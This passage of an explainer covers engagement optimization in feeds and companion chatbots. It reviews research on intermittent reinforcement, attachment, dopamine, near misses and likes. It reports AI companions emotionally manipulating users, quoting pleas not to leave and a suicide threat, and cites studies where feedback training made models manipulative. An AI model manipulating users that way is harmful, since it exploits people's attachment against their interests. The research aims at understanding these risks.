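# Engagement optimization that targets attachment and intermittent reinforcement

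## What does it mean for a system to exploit attachment or unpredictable reward?

Engagement optimization means choosing what a recommender or chatbot shows people, or training it to choose, so that they use it more. Companies do this because use tends to bring in money through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Many ways of increasing use are harmless or welcome, such as improving search. But people also tend to persist when rewards arrive unpredictably, and to grow attached to whatever seems to respond to them. The concern is that a system tuned only for use might come to rely on these two tendencies, whether or not the person benefits.

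A video app might have a few clips that a particular viewer will love and many that she will merely tolerate. If the app showed her the best clips first, she might leave happy after five minutes. If it scattered them, one after three dull clips and the next after eleven, she would always have a reason to swipe again. If scattering the clips holds viewers longer, software that ranks clips by their effect on viewing time could learn to do it by trial and error, without anyone writing a rule for it.

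Real examples of the chatbot case come from companion apps, which are sold as an artificial friend, partner or character to talk to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye to the chatbots in six such apps and recorded replies like "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

### How the systems choose

An engagement metric is a logged measure of use, such as session length, messages sent, reactions or return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from the companion app Chai. Mean conversation length is the number of messages users sent divided by the number of conversations. Day-30 retention is the fraction of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

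A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, by which a system chooses its next item or message. A reward model is a separate model that predicts some signal from the user, and its scores help select the policy's outputs or train the policy. At Chai, the reward model estimated the probability that a candidate reply was engaging, given the recent conversation. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message afterward. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. The training label was the same whether the user wrote back out of delight, worry or irritation.

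A recommender picks from items that already exist, so it controls which ones a user sees, in what order and when. It cannot show a tearful plea unless somebody has filmed one. A chatbot writes the next message itself, so it can compose a plea for one person, using her name and something she confided yesterday. Unpredictable reward is therefore mostly a concern with feeds, and attachment mostly a concern with chatbots. The division is loose, though, because a chatbot can also reward unpredictably by being warm on some days and cool on others, and a feed can exploit attachment by repeatedly leading a viewer back to a performer they love.

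### The tendencies at issue

Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding only some instances of a behavior. A slot machine uses a variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of responses needed for a reward varies around an average, so any pull could pay out. After the rewards stop, behavior learned this way tends to last longer than behavior that was rewarded every time.

Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular figure. An attached person seeks closeness to that figure, turns to it for comfort, and feels distress when separated from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) distinguishes attachment from caregiving, the urge to look after someone who seems in need. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay engages both, because the user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons a figure that seems distressed.

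A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a performer, character or other figure who does not know the person. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956, writing about mass media audiences. Chatbots fit this definition awkwardly because they reply. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the interaction is significant because the user perceives a relationship, largely regardless of whether the machine reciprocates.

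Wanting is the motivation to pursue something, and liking is the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the two depend on different brain processes, so a person may pursue something harder and harder without enjoying it any more than before. If this can happen with an app, a record of how much someone uses it will not show whether they enjoy it.

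### Designed, imitated or learned

A chatbot's pleading with users can originate in several ways. A designer may have written it in, for example through a hidden instruction to act hurt when the user leaves. The model may have imitated it from human text or from a persona that someone asked it to play. Or training on an engagement metric may have selected it because conversations with pleading ran longer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these routes. It notes that designers generally craft deceptive interfaces by hand, that novels and other training text contain plenty of manipulation to copy, and that a system optimized on clicks or approval has an incentive to obtain them through manipulation.

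Behavior that seems to exploit attachment may only be imitation, a possibility that is easy to underrate. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. The companion was a user-made version of a book character who has a mental illness, and she had not known the book when she started. The threat may have been only an accurate portrayal of that character.

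Other research makes this reading plausible even where nobody has assigned a role. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that models learn to simulate the speakers in their training text, and that later training assembles an assistant from fragments of many such speakers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained further on stories about human characters, the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits exist within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training, long before any user has responded to it. These papers don't show that a given app's pleading came from fiction, but they do mean that a model could plead even if pleading had never made anyone use it longer.

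For that reason, only selection by the metric is evidence that a system has learned to exploit people. If the system learned the behavior, the behavior would be absent or rarer without the metric. A scripted plea would remain even if the company deleted all its usage logs, and an imitated one would appear even in a model that had never interacted with a user. Both may harm the reader just as much as a learned one. But they call for different remedies (deleting the script, changing the persona), and neither is a reason to expect that more optimization will produce more of the behavior.

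Evidence of learning therefore comes from comparing a system before and after training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Comparing the model with its earlier version let the researchers attribute the change to the feedback. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of learning can happen, but not how often it happens in products.

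Chai's tests could have shown how much of the pleading in a live product came from imitation and how much from selection. The base chatbot was fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. Irvine and colleagues gave some users this chatbot alone and others the same chatbot with the reward model choosing among its drafts. Any pleading in the first group would have come from the base model and its persona, and any additional pleading in the second from selection. But the metrics they define are conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention, none of which measures whether the chatbot pleaded.

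Without such a comparison, it is easy to misjudge where the behavior came from. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, notes that Flourish, a wellness-oriented app in the goodbye audit, produced no manipulative farewells, and concludes that such manipulation is a design choice. Flourish does show that companion apps can avoid manipulative farewells, but not that the other companies chose to use them. Those companies may have used different models, personas or training, and may never have checked for manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues are more careful, and leave it to future research to determine whether optimization, prompting or fine-tuning produced the farewells they observed.

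The origins can also mix. Suppose a company writes twenty personas, tries each on a slice of its users and keeps the one with the best retention. People wrote every persona, but if the company keeps a clingy one, it does so because clinginess raised use. It makes sense to count this as learning too, by the company and its software together, though an auditor who looked only at the model's weights would miss it.

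### When does raising use become exploitation?

An engagement metric alone cannot show whether a system exploits its users or gives them what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

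They model this by giving each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*, and otherwise wants nothing more that session. Each item also has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − *q*) items the user wanted and *p*/(1 − *p*) items they did not.

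In an invented example with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, a session averages ten items, all of them wanted. With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 8/9, it also averages ten, but the person wanted only two and consumed the other eight on impulse. Average session length in the logs would be the same. If each wanted item is worth 6 to the person and every item takes time worth 1, the average net gain is 50 from the first session and 2 from the second. If *p* were slightly higher, the second person would be better off never opening the app, which is how the model produces heavy users who abruptly quit.

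Under the working definition here, a system exploits a user when it actually increases their use through a psychological tendency, such as persistence or attachment, rather than through usefulness, and the user gains nothing they would consider worthwhile on informed reflection. Heavy use alone is not exploitation. The idea is close to what Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to obtain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The definition here is easier to meet, since an evening the user regrets is enough, even without lasting harm.

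It also leaves out secrecy, which many accounts of manipulation include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. But a plea not to leave is made openly, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as the classic example of manipulation that a test for hiddenness misses. Intent is left out because, as Carroll and colleagues found, researchers do not agree on how to measure it in a machine.

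A gripping novel tests the definition. Its cliffhangers keep people reading late into the night, but most readers are glad of the book the next day, and they picked it up wanting that suspense. A chatbot can also create suspense, by answering a goodbye with an announcement that it has one more thing to say. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, that line kept people chatting longer and made them more curious, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who had received a plain farewell. A novel usually satisfies the curiosity it creates. A serial that never did, and kept selling installments, would be a fair candidate for exploitation, and the definition should cover it even though it is literature.

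The test for exploitation is the same for people and for software. Warm friends also say "stay a bit longer", and people stay because they are attached. In return they get the friendship, which they would endorse on almost any reflection. A friend who makes people feel guilty every time they leave, and whose company they would not defend to themselves afterward, does exploit them in this sense.

A tool that people open every day because it is useful, such as a map that gets them home, does not exploit them. Frequent use alone does not create a relationship. Kirk and colleagues observe that people in Britain average almost five hours a day on their phones without seeing the phone as a participant in their social lives. Influence is not in itself the problem either. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. The software has to change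 what students believe to be of any use, and a student can ask for that change.

The lonely person who values a chatbot is a much harder case. Users in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, defend their relationships in considered terms. One who still sees friends but has lost interest in dating writes, "I genuinely feel something for these characters." Calling such a person exploited because they are lonely and use the app a lot would ignore their own judgment, the only one the definition relies on. But a person can endorse the relationship without endorsing everything that keeps it going. A 20-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study said that talking with his companion about autism and his family helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He also described wanting to leave one companion platform but being drawn back by the characters' moving faces.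 The definition therefore applies to particular behaviors of a system, and one product can contain some that exploit and some that do not.

Another difficulty is that months with a companion can change what a person endorses. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how much time they would want to spend with a system, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers may conflict. Someone who said in January that she wanted to meet people, and in June that she no longer does, may have learned something about herself, or the companion may have weakened that wish. The definition doesn't specify which answer should count.

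## What do unpredictable rewards do to behavior and the brain?

The idea that a feed could hold viewers by scattering its best clips rests on research that began with animals pressing a bar for food. In the psychologist B. F. Skinner's early experiments, either every press produced a pellet or none did. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's 2015 edition of *Schedules of Reinforcement*, which Charles Ferster and Skinner published in 1957, Skinner then gave a pellet only for the first press made at least a minute after the previous pellet. To his amazement, the animals pressed more. He later gave a pellet after a set number of presses, in sessions that sometimes lasted 24 hours, and the animals responded in a very different pattern.

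### The four schedules

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. The rule can require a number of responses (a ratio schedule) or a period of time (an interval schedule), and either can be fixed or vary around an average. The patterns below come from Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*, a textbook chart of Skinner's data.

| Schedule | Which response earns the reward | Usual pattern | Everyday case |
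|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every *n*th response | Fast, with a pause after each reward | A café card that makes every tenth coffee free |
| Variable ratio | One after a number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and steady, with hardly any pausing | Selling door to door |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause, then a rapid rise until the next reward | Checking the mailbox as delivery time approaches |
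| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average | Moderate and steady | Checking for a message that could arrive at any moment |

The pauses make sense because someone who has just had a free coffee knows the next one is a long way off, whereas on a variable schedule the very next response might bring a reward. Responding is faster on ratio schedules because extra effort brings the reward sooner. On interval schedules it mostly doesn't, since checking for a message every ten seconds won't make anyone write one. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules* reports this difference in both people and pigeons.

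Gambling machines use a close relative of the variable-ratio schedule, the random-ratio schedule. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that a variable-ratio schedule follows a list of winning and losing trials drawn up beforehand, while a random-ratio schedule uses a random number generator for each trial. If the list contains every wait from 1 to 19 plays equally often, for an average of ten, a player who has lost 18 times in a row is certain to win on the next play. On a random-ratio machine that pays one time in ten on average, the same player's chance is still one in ten, so the feeling that a win is due is mistaken. About 4% of waits on that machine last longer than thirty plays.

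In practice the two schedules seem to produce similar behavior. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) cites one comparison in gambling and one in animals. Neither found a difference, though the paper notes that the gambling study had weaknesses.

### Persistence after the rewards stop

When rewards stop for good, the rewarded behavior gradually dies away, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction takes longer if the behavior was rewarded only some of the time rather than every time. This partial reinforcement extinction effect looks paradoxical because weaker training produces a more durable habit.

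The simplest explanation is that unreliable rewards make it hard to notice when they have ended. If every press used to bring a reward, a single miss is evidence of a change. But if presses were rewarded at random, one time in ten, misses are normal, and a run of *n* misses has probability 0.9ⁿ even when nothing has changed. That probability is 5.2% for 28 misses and 4.7% for 29, so someone who gives up only once it falls below 5% will press 29 times without a reward, even with no stubbornness or craving. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a learning program that judged whether conditions had changed by the time since its last reward, and it also showed the extinction effect.

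James and colleagues tested the effect in 122 people with a simulated slot machine. The machine paid on 30% of gambles for some players and 70% for others, with either three or ten seconds between plays. Once a player had won £10, the machine secretly stopped paying for the last 50 plays, and the player could gamble or skip each time. Nine straight losses would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the 30% machine were still paying normally, as would three straight losses on the 70% machine. Players kept gambling for longer than that. With the three-second gap, the study's regression implies that a player of average impulsivity and depression gambled on about 19 of the last 50 plays after the 30% machine, and about 8 after the 70% machine.

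The experiment is good evidence that the effect occurs in people, but the game paid better than a casino does. Each gamble cost 3 pence and the average win was 20 pence, so players had made money even on the machine that paid less, and spending a few more pence was a cheap way to find out whether it still paid.

While the machine was still paying out, however, the result was reversed, and players gambled more on the 70% machine. A working feed is closer to this case, because it still delivers good clips. The extinction effect could explain why someone keeps opening an app that has gone stale, but it gives no reason to think that making good clips rarer will raise use while they keep coming.

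Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) review several explanations in *Affective–associative two-process theory*. According to Amsel's frustration theory, an animal on a partial schedule often misses a reward and then gets one soon afterward, so it learns to keep working while frustrated. An animal that is rewarded every time has no chance to learn this. Memory could also explain the effect, without involving emotion. According to *Avian Emotions*, when trials follow each other closely, the animal still remembers the last outcome, and a partially rewarded animal has learned to respond while remembering a failure.

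Another explanation depends on counting the rewards an animal has missed instead of the responses it has made. Suppose animals give up after missing three expected rewards. An animal that used to get a reward for every press will stop after three presses, and one that got a reward for one press in ten will stop after thirty. The second animal looks more persistent only when persistence is measured in presses, because both stop after the same number of missed rewards.

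The effect can also reverse. It shows up most consistently when researchers train one group on reliable rewards and another on unreliable ones. When the same individual learns both, the results conflict. Lowe and colleagues compare an experiment on rats, which showed the usual effect, with one on people, who persisted longer at the task that had been reliable. In the rat experiment each signal had its own lever, while in the human one the same strategy was correct for both signals. Their computer model reproduces both results. In the model, expecting no food made the rats more likely to press the lever they had learned to press under uncertainty. The human task had no second correct response that could be strengthened in this way. A person with several apps on one phone may be closer to the experiments in which each individual learns both, so the effect might be weak or even reversed.

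A study in mice raises a further doubt. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained mice with one cue that lasted 10 seconds on average and led to a sugar pellet half the time, and another that lasted 20 seconds on average and always led to one, so both cues delivered the same amount of sugar per second. When the sugar stopped, responding to the two cues faded equally fast. The researchers don't claim that slower fading after unpredictable rewards is an illusion, because rats show it in comparable experiments, and so do mice when the reward rates aren't equalized. But some of the effect attributed to unpredictability may come from a lower rate of reward.

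### Surprise and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. On one influential theory, the cells that release it report reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = *r* − *V*

Here *r* is the reward and *V* is the expectation. After each trial the learner shifts its expectation by a fraction α of the error δ, so the new *V* equals *V* + αδ. If a reward of size 1 always follows a cue, α is 0.1 and the learner starts with no expectation, the first error is 1, the next 0.9 and the next 0.81. After 22 rewards the error is below 0.1, and the learner almost fully expects the reward.

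If the reward follows the cue only half the time, the expectation settles around 0.5, so a reward produces an error of about +0.5 and a miss about −0.5, however long training continues. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, suggest that the brain treats this as a situation where learning is never complete, which would keep dopamine levels raised. The equation alone doesn't imply this, because the two errors average zero. An unreliable reward yields more dopamine overall only if good surprises raise its release more than bad ones lower it, or if something else raises it during the wait.

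The equation also shows why the size of the payoff matters as much as the odds. A prize of 2 that comes half the time and a prize of 10 that comes one time in ten are both worth 1 on average, but the first produces errors of +1 and −1, while the second produces −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise. An even chance gives the most surprise only if the size of the prize stays the same, and most real sources of reward, such as video feeds, vary both the odds and the size.

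The best-known evidence that dopamine neurons respond during the wait for an uncertain reward comes from recordings that Fiorillo and colleagues made in monkeys in 2003. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* (Zack, Featherstone and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. Different pictures signaled a 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice. Between the picture and the juice, the neurons fired little when juice was certain, more at 25% and 75%, and most at 50%, and their firing increased as the time for juice approached. Firing was about the same at 25% and 75%, even though juice was three times as likely at 75%, so the neurons were tracking uncertainty rather than expected reward.

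Some human evidence also supports this. *What motivates gambling behavior?* (Anselme and Robinson, 2013) cites brain imaging of pathological gamblers in which dopamine release was highest when winning and losing were equally likely.

Zack and colleagues connect these findings to casinos by noting that one commercial slot machine paid out on 46% of spins, close to the point of greatest uncertainty. But that figure includes every payout, and modern machines often return less than the player bet while playing the lights and sounds of a win. James and colleagues put the chance of a win on a mechanical three-reel machine at 9%. Whether slot machines are near the peak of the monkeys' curve therefore depends on whether a player's brain responds to getting back 20 cents from a dollar bet as a reward.

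### Does uncertainty itself attract?

Incentive salience is the pull, or "wanting," that a cue such as a sight or sound acquires by predicting a reward. Robinson and Berridge argue that wanting is separate from liking, citing experiments on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two key brain regions. The rats never sought food, but their faces showed normal enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. People can show a similar split between wanting and liking without knowing it. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

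Researchers measure how strongly a cue attracts rats by sliding a lever into the cage for a few seconds and then delivering food, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff or gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, wait at the food dish. Both learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but dopamine surges when the lever appears only in sign-trackers. This counts against the view that dopamine only signals prediction errors, because two animals with the same knowledge should then show the same signal.

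Heck and colleagues report from work on several species that sign-tracking usually becomes stronger and more persistent when food follows the lever only half the time. Goal-tracking tends to weaken. Sign-trackers also release more dopamine when the food is uncertain than when it is certain.

Heck and colleagues point out that incentive salience theory alone predicts the opposite, although this effect is often presented as a natural consequence of it. According to the theory, a cue becomes attractive because of the reward it predicts, so a lever that delivers half as much food should be less attractive. The theory therefore needs an addition, and they discuss several candidates. An unreliable cue might act as a challenge, mobilizing stress hormones and effort that raise dopamine indirectly. Persistent prediction errors might keep the dopamine system active. Or the animal might be searching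 for a sign of when food is coming, which would often be sensible in the wild. They think no single mechanism explains the whole effect.

Animals that respond vigorously for uncertain rewards may not prefer them. According to Heck and colleagues, animals that can choose between certain and uncertain rewards almost never prefer the uncertain ones. Anselme and Robinson had written in 2013 that mammals and birds tend to prefer the uncertain option, and cited cases where they did so even when it gave them less food. Anselme is an author of both papers, so the difference may reflect a change of mind or the experiments each paper relies on. If the later account is right, a rat will gnaw hardest at a lever with unpredictable rewards even though it would choose a dependable one. Similarly, people could spend a lot of time on an unpredictable app even if they would prefer a predictable version.

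The more serious worry is sensitization, a lasting increase in how strongly the dopamine system reacts. Robinson and Berridge proposed it to explain drug addiction, but uncertainty might produce some of the same change without a drug. Zack and colleagues describe an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily one-hour sessions. One group earned it after every twentieth press, and the other after a varying number of presses that averaged twenty. The researchers then gave both groups a small dose of amphetamine, which acts on dopamine and makes rats run about. The rats from the variable schedule ran 50% more than the others. The groups did not differ after an injection of salt water, so the variable schedule hadn't simply made the rats restless.

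Zack and colleagues tested whether uncertainty has this effect even when the animal has nothing to press. Over 15 sessions, rats saw a light that preceded sugar water on a percentage of trials that varied by group. In all three of their studies, the 50% group was the most active after later doses of amphetamine. However, the effects were modest, and activity did not consistently rise with uncertainty. In the first study, on an initial low dose, the 25% group was the least active, though it had faced more uncertainty than the 100% group. The differences at that dose were not statistically significant, with only eight rats in each group. The 50% group was also less keen on the sugar itself, poking their noses into the dispenser less during the light than rats that always got sugar.

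Early experience may matter most. Anselme and Robinson report that rats exposed to highly uncertain rewards for their first eight days kept responding more strongly to the cues for at least 20 more days, even as the rewards became more predictable. Rats that had eight days of certain rewards before uncertain ones showed no such change. If people respond similarly, their first weeks with a product would influence them more than later ones, but nobody has established this.

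### Near misses

Little evidence supports the slot machine lore that near misses keep people playing. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Skinner proposed in 1953 that it might work as a small reward, and the idea has spread well beyond casinos.

Pisklak and colleagues re-examined the most-cited near-miss studies. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, people saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45% of plays before the machine stopped paying. They then made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more plays, respectively, which led to the claim that 30% is the ideal rate. But the spread within each group was larger than the group's average. Near misses also stopped when the wins did, so it's hard to see how they could have kept anyone playing. In another study, by Côté and colleagues, a near miss came before every win. Nine of the twelve near misses were followed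 by a win, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play. Players were right to find that encouraging, but no normal slot machine works that way.

They then ran their own tests. Pigeons and people played a game in which three lit circles meant a win. When the wins stopped, some got extra near misses in their place (the first two circles lit), and others got "far misses" (the last two lit). Near misses did not prolong play among the 178 people who played long enough to reach this phase. The two pigeon experiments found differences in opposite directions, neither of them statistically significant.

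This doesn't quite prove that near misses have no effect, because the human data favored "no effect" over an effect by only about 2.4 to 1. In a last experiment, the researchers trained pigeons until they clearly responded to a signal for food, but this signal also failed to prolong pecking once the food stopped. The test may therefore be a poor way of detecting near-miss effects. That weakens the evidence on both sides, since the famous positive findings came from the same kind of test.

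Near misses do affect how people feel. In a preregistered study, *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble* (2020), Stange and Dixon gave 137 students a $5 win on one scratch card, then either a near miss or an ordinary loss on the next. The near miss produced a stronger urge to keep gambling. However, 16% of the near-miss group spent their winnings on another card, compared with 21% of the ordinary-loss group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking app users how tempted they feel may therefore not show whether near misses change what they do.

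*Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still repeats the older claim that near misses on 30% of spins drive persistence. Anselme and Robinson report that experiments have also failed to support another popular claim, that an early big win hooks people.

### From rats and slot machines to people

Direct evidence on partial reinforcement in human gamblers is thin, as James and colleagues acknowledge. One study they cite found that frequent gamblers took longer than occasional ones to stop responding after partial reinforcement. That could be because years of gambling changed them, or because persistent people become frequent gamblers.

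Their slot machine experiment also suggests that timing matters, which popular accounts mostly ignore. After the 30% machine stopped paying, players with a ten-second gap between plays gambled on about 26 of the 50 losing plays, compared with 19 for those with a three-second gap. This result is less certain than the main one because the researchers had excluded three players from the long-gap group who quit almost immediately, which raised that group's average. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that faster play is always more gripping. In *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, James and colleagues (2016) argue that phones may make gambling habits easier to acquire because people use them in scattered bursts, with long gaps between plays.

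The parallel with animals is best supported for attention. In a typical experiment, people search a screen for a diamond among circles, and the color of one circle shows how many points a quick answer will earn. Looking at that circle slows them down, but they look anyway, especially when its color signals 500 points rather than 10. Heck and colleagues review a growing number of studies in which a color that could mean either 500 or 10 points drew the eye more than colors with a predictable value, even after the experimenters had told people that the color predicted nothing. The effect faded after the first block of trials in at least one study but lasted in others.

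Heck and colleagues also describe experiments that measured both how long people looked at a reward cue and how much harder it made them work for a reward. People looked longest at cues of middling reliability, but reliable cues increased their effort the most. On this evidence, an unpredictable notification might be very good at making someone glance at the phone, while a dependable one would do more to make them open the app.

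Much of what makes the animal findings alarming has not been tested in people. Researchers have not systematically studied whether uncertainty makes people respond more vigorously or persistently to a cue, as it does rats, and no experiment has tied the attention effect in people to dopamine. The rat studies also do not show that exposure to uncertain rewards can by itself make a person addicted. Robinson and Berridge stress that even with drugs, only vulnerable individuals become sensitized, and cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

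Heck and colleagues nonetheless endorse the popular comparison between apps and slot machines, writing that infinite scrolling, unpredictable notifications and swipe-to-refresh "replicate variable-ratio reward schedules". The resemblance is real but loose. A gambler pays to play and gets a clear outcome, while a swipe takes a moment and leads to a clip that may be dull, decent or wonderful. A slot machine also picks its outcomes at random, whoever is playing, whereas a feed can adjust to how long a particular viewer will put up with dull clips. That could make a feed more effective than a slot machine or simply better at giving people what they like, and finding out which requires studies of likes and feeds themselves. Experiments with pellets and points are an even weaker guide to the effects of inconsistent affection from a partner or a chatbot, because the person receiving it may also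 be attached to whoever gives it.

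## Do likes and feeds act on people as unpredictable rewards?

Researchers and journalists often compare social media to a Skinner box, the cage in which a rat presses a lever for food. Posting or swiping is the lever press, and a like or a good clip is the food. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) makes the typical claim that platforms hand out likes, tokens and pleasurable content on intermittent schedules, which trigger dopamine pathways and make people crave another visit. It is easy to see that likes arrive irregularly, but harder to establish that the irregularity affects people in this way.

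If social media works like a slot machine, rewards should change how often people post or check, and unpredictability should have an effect beyond that of the average reward. Suppose two people both average ten likes per post, but one gets about ten every time, while the other usually gets none and occasionally gets a hundred. The person with erratic likes should post more, or keep posting longer after the likes stop. If only the average reward mattered, social media would resemble a slot machine no more than any paid work does, since people tend to do more of what pays better.

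### Do likes make people post more?

Likes seem to be rewarding. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, describes a brain-imaging study by Sherman and colleagues that used a simulated Instagram. Adolescents showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in reward, when they looked at photographs with many likes than at photographs with few.

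Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes also change what people do. They analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They adapted their model from research on rats. *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* explains that a rat in these experiments can press a lever whenever it likes, much as people can choose when to post.

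In the model, a user waits for a time τ before posting again, and the net result of the post is

δ = *R* − *C*/τ − *R̄*τ

Here *R* is the number of likes, and *C* sets the penalty for effort, which is highest for posts in quick succession. *R̄* is the average net reward the user expects, so *R̄*τ is what the user gives up by waiting. After each post, the user moves *R̄* up or down by a fraction of δ. The user also adjusts how long to wait. After a wait longer than the previous one, a positive δ makes later waits longer and a negative δ makes them shorter.

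When the number of likes doesn't depend on the wait, δ is largest when the wait is √(*C*/*R̄*). If *C* is 4 and *R̄* is 1, the best wait is 2 days, and if *R̄* rises to 4, it is 1 day. The formula doesn't include how much the likes vary, so someone who gets ten likes every time should settle into roughly the same rhythm as someone who gets a hundred every tenth time. The best-known evidence for the Skinner box comparison therefore supports a model in which unpredictability has no effect of its own.

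The model predicted the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. When a user's estimated average reward was high rather than low, the gaps between their posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18% shorter on the forums. These figures alone can't prove that likes caused the faster posting, because someone on vacation, for example, may take better pictures and also post more of them.

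The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that they thought came from other participants. For half the session each post got between 0 and 9 likes, and for the other half between 10 and 19. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were low. This is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, but the effect is modest given that the average number of likes more than tripled, from 4.5 to 14.5. The experiment could not show an effect of unpredictability, because the number of likes varied by the same amount in both halves. Relative to the average, it varied less in the half when people posted faster.

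A much larger experiment on Twitter also found a small average effect. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyzes data on 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter showed the tweets of randomly chosen users to more people, which brought those users more likes, retweets and replies. The researchers estimate that each extra reaction led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, each extra reaction added over 2.12 minutes, about 19 times as much as for the median user. These highly responsive users tended to have older accounts and more connections, but used Twitter less regularly.

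Some of that extra time may have had little to do with seeking reward, because a reply also gives its recipient something to read and answer. The differences in how strongly users responded matter more for the question of exploitation. Mummalaneni and colleagues recommend that platforms identify the most responsive users and arrange for them to receive more reactions. Doing so would raise total use while leaving most people's behavior almost unchanged, and an average across all users would hide the effect on those targeted.

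### When fewer likes lead to faster posting

In *Why People Post*, Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann (2024) studied over 1.2 million posts by 3,500 users and found that people posted again sooner when their last post had received fewer likes, the opposite of what the Skinner box comparison predicts. The working-paper version reports this result on Instagram, Twitter and Mastodon.

Their explanation is that people treat likes as a measure of status. In their model, a user posts when the status they expect from the next post is higher than their current status. Someone whose last photo got 3 likes and who expects 8 for the next one would gain by posting, while someone whose last photo got 50 and who expects 20 would do better to leave it at the top of their page. In an experiment with 200 social media users, the researchers varied the likes on a person's last post and the likes they could expect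 on the next. People were more inclined to post again when they could expect to improve their status.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Lindström and colleagues measured a running average of likes over many posts and adjusted for the likes on the most recent one, while Nitsch and colleagues looked at the likes on the most recent post. A person could post more in a month when their photos are getting many likes and still hurry to post again after one that gets few. But if a disappointing post makes people try again, likes don't simply strengthen whatever behavior came just before them, as food pellets do.

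Nitsch and colleagues also argue that platforms get the most posts when likes are rare but large, because most users then have low status and high hopes of gaining more. They note that the median tweet by the median user gets no likes. Their argument is close to the claim that erratic rewards keep people posting, but their evidence is a simulation of their own model. If they are right, people keep posting because they hope to gain status, which doesn't require any special response to uncertainty in the brain.

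### Habit and checking

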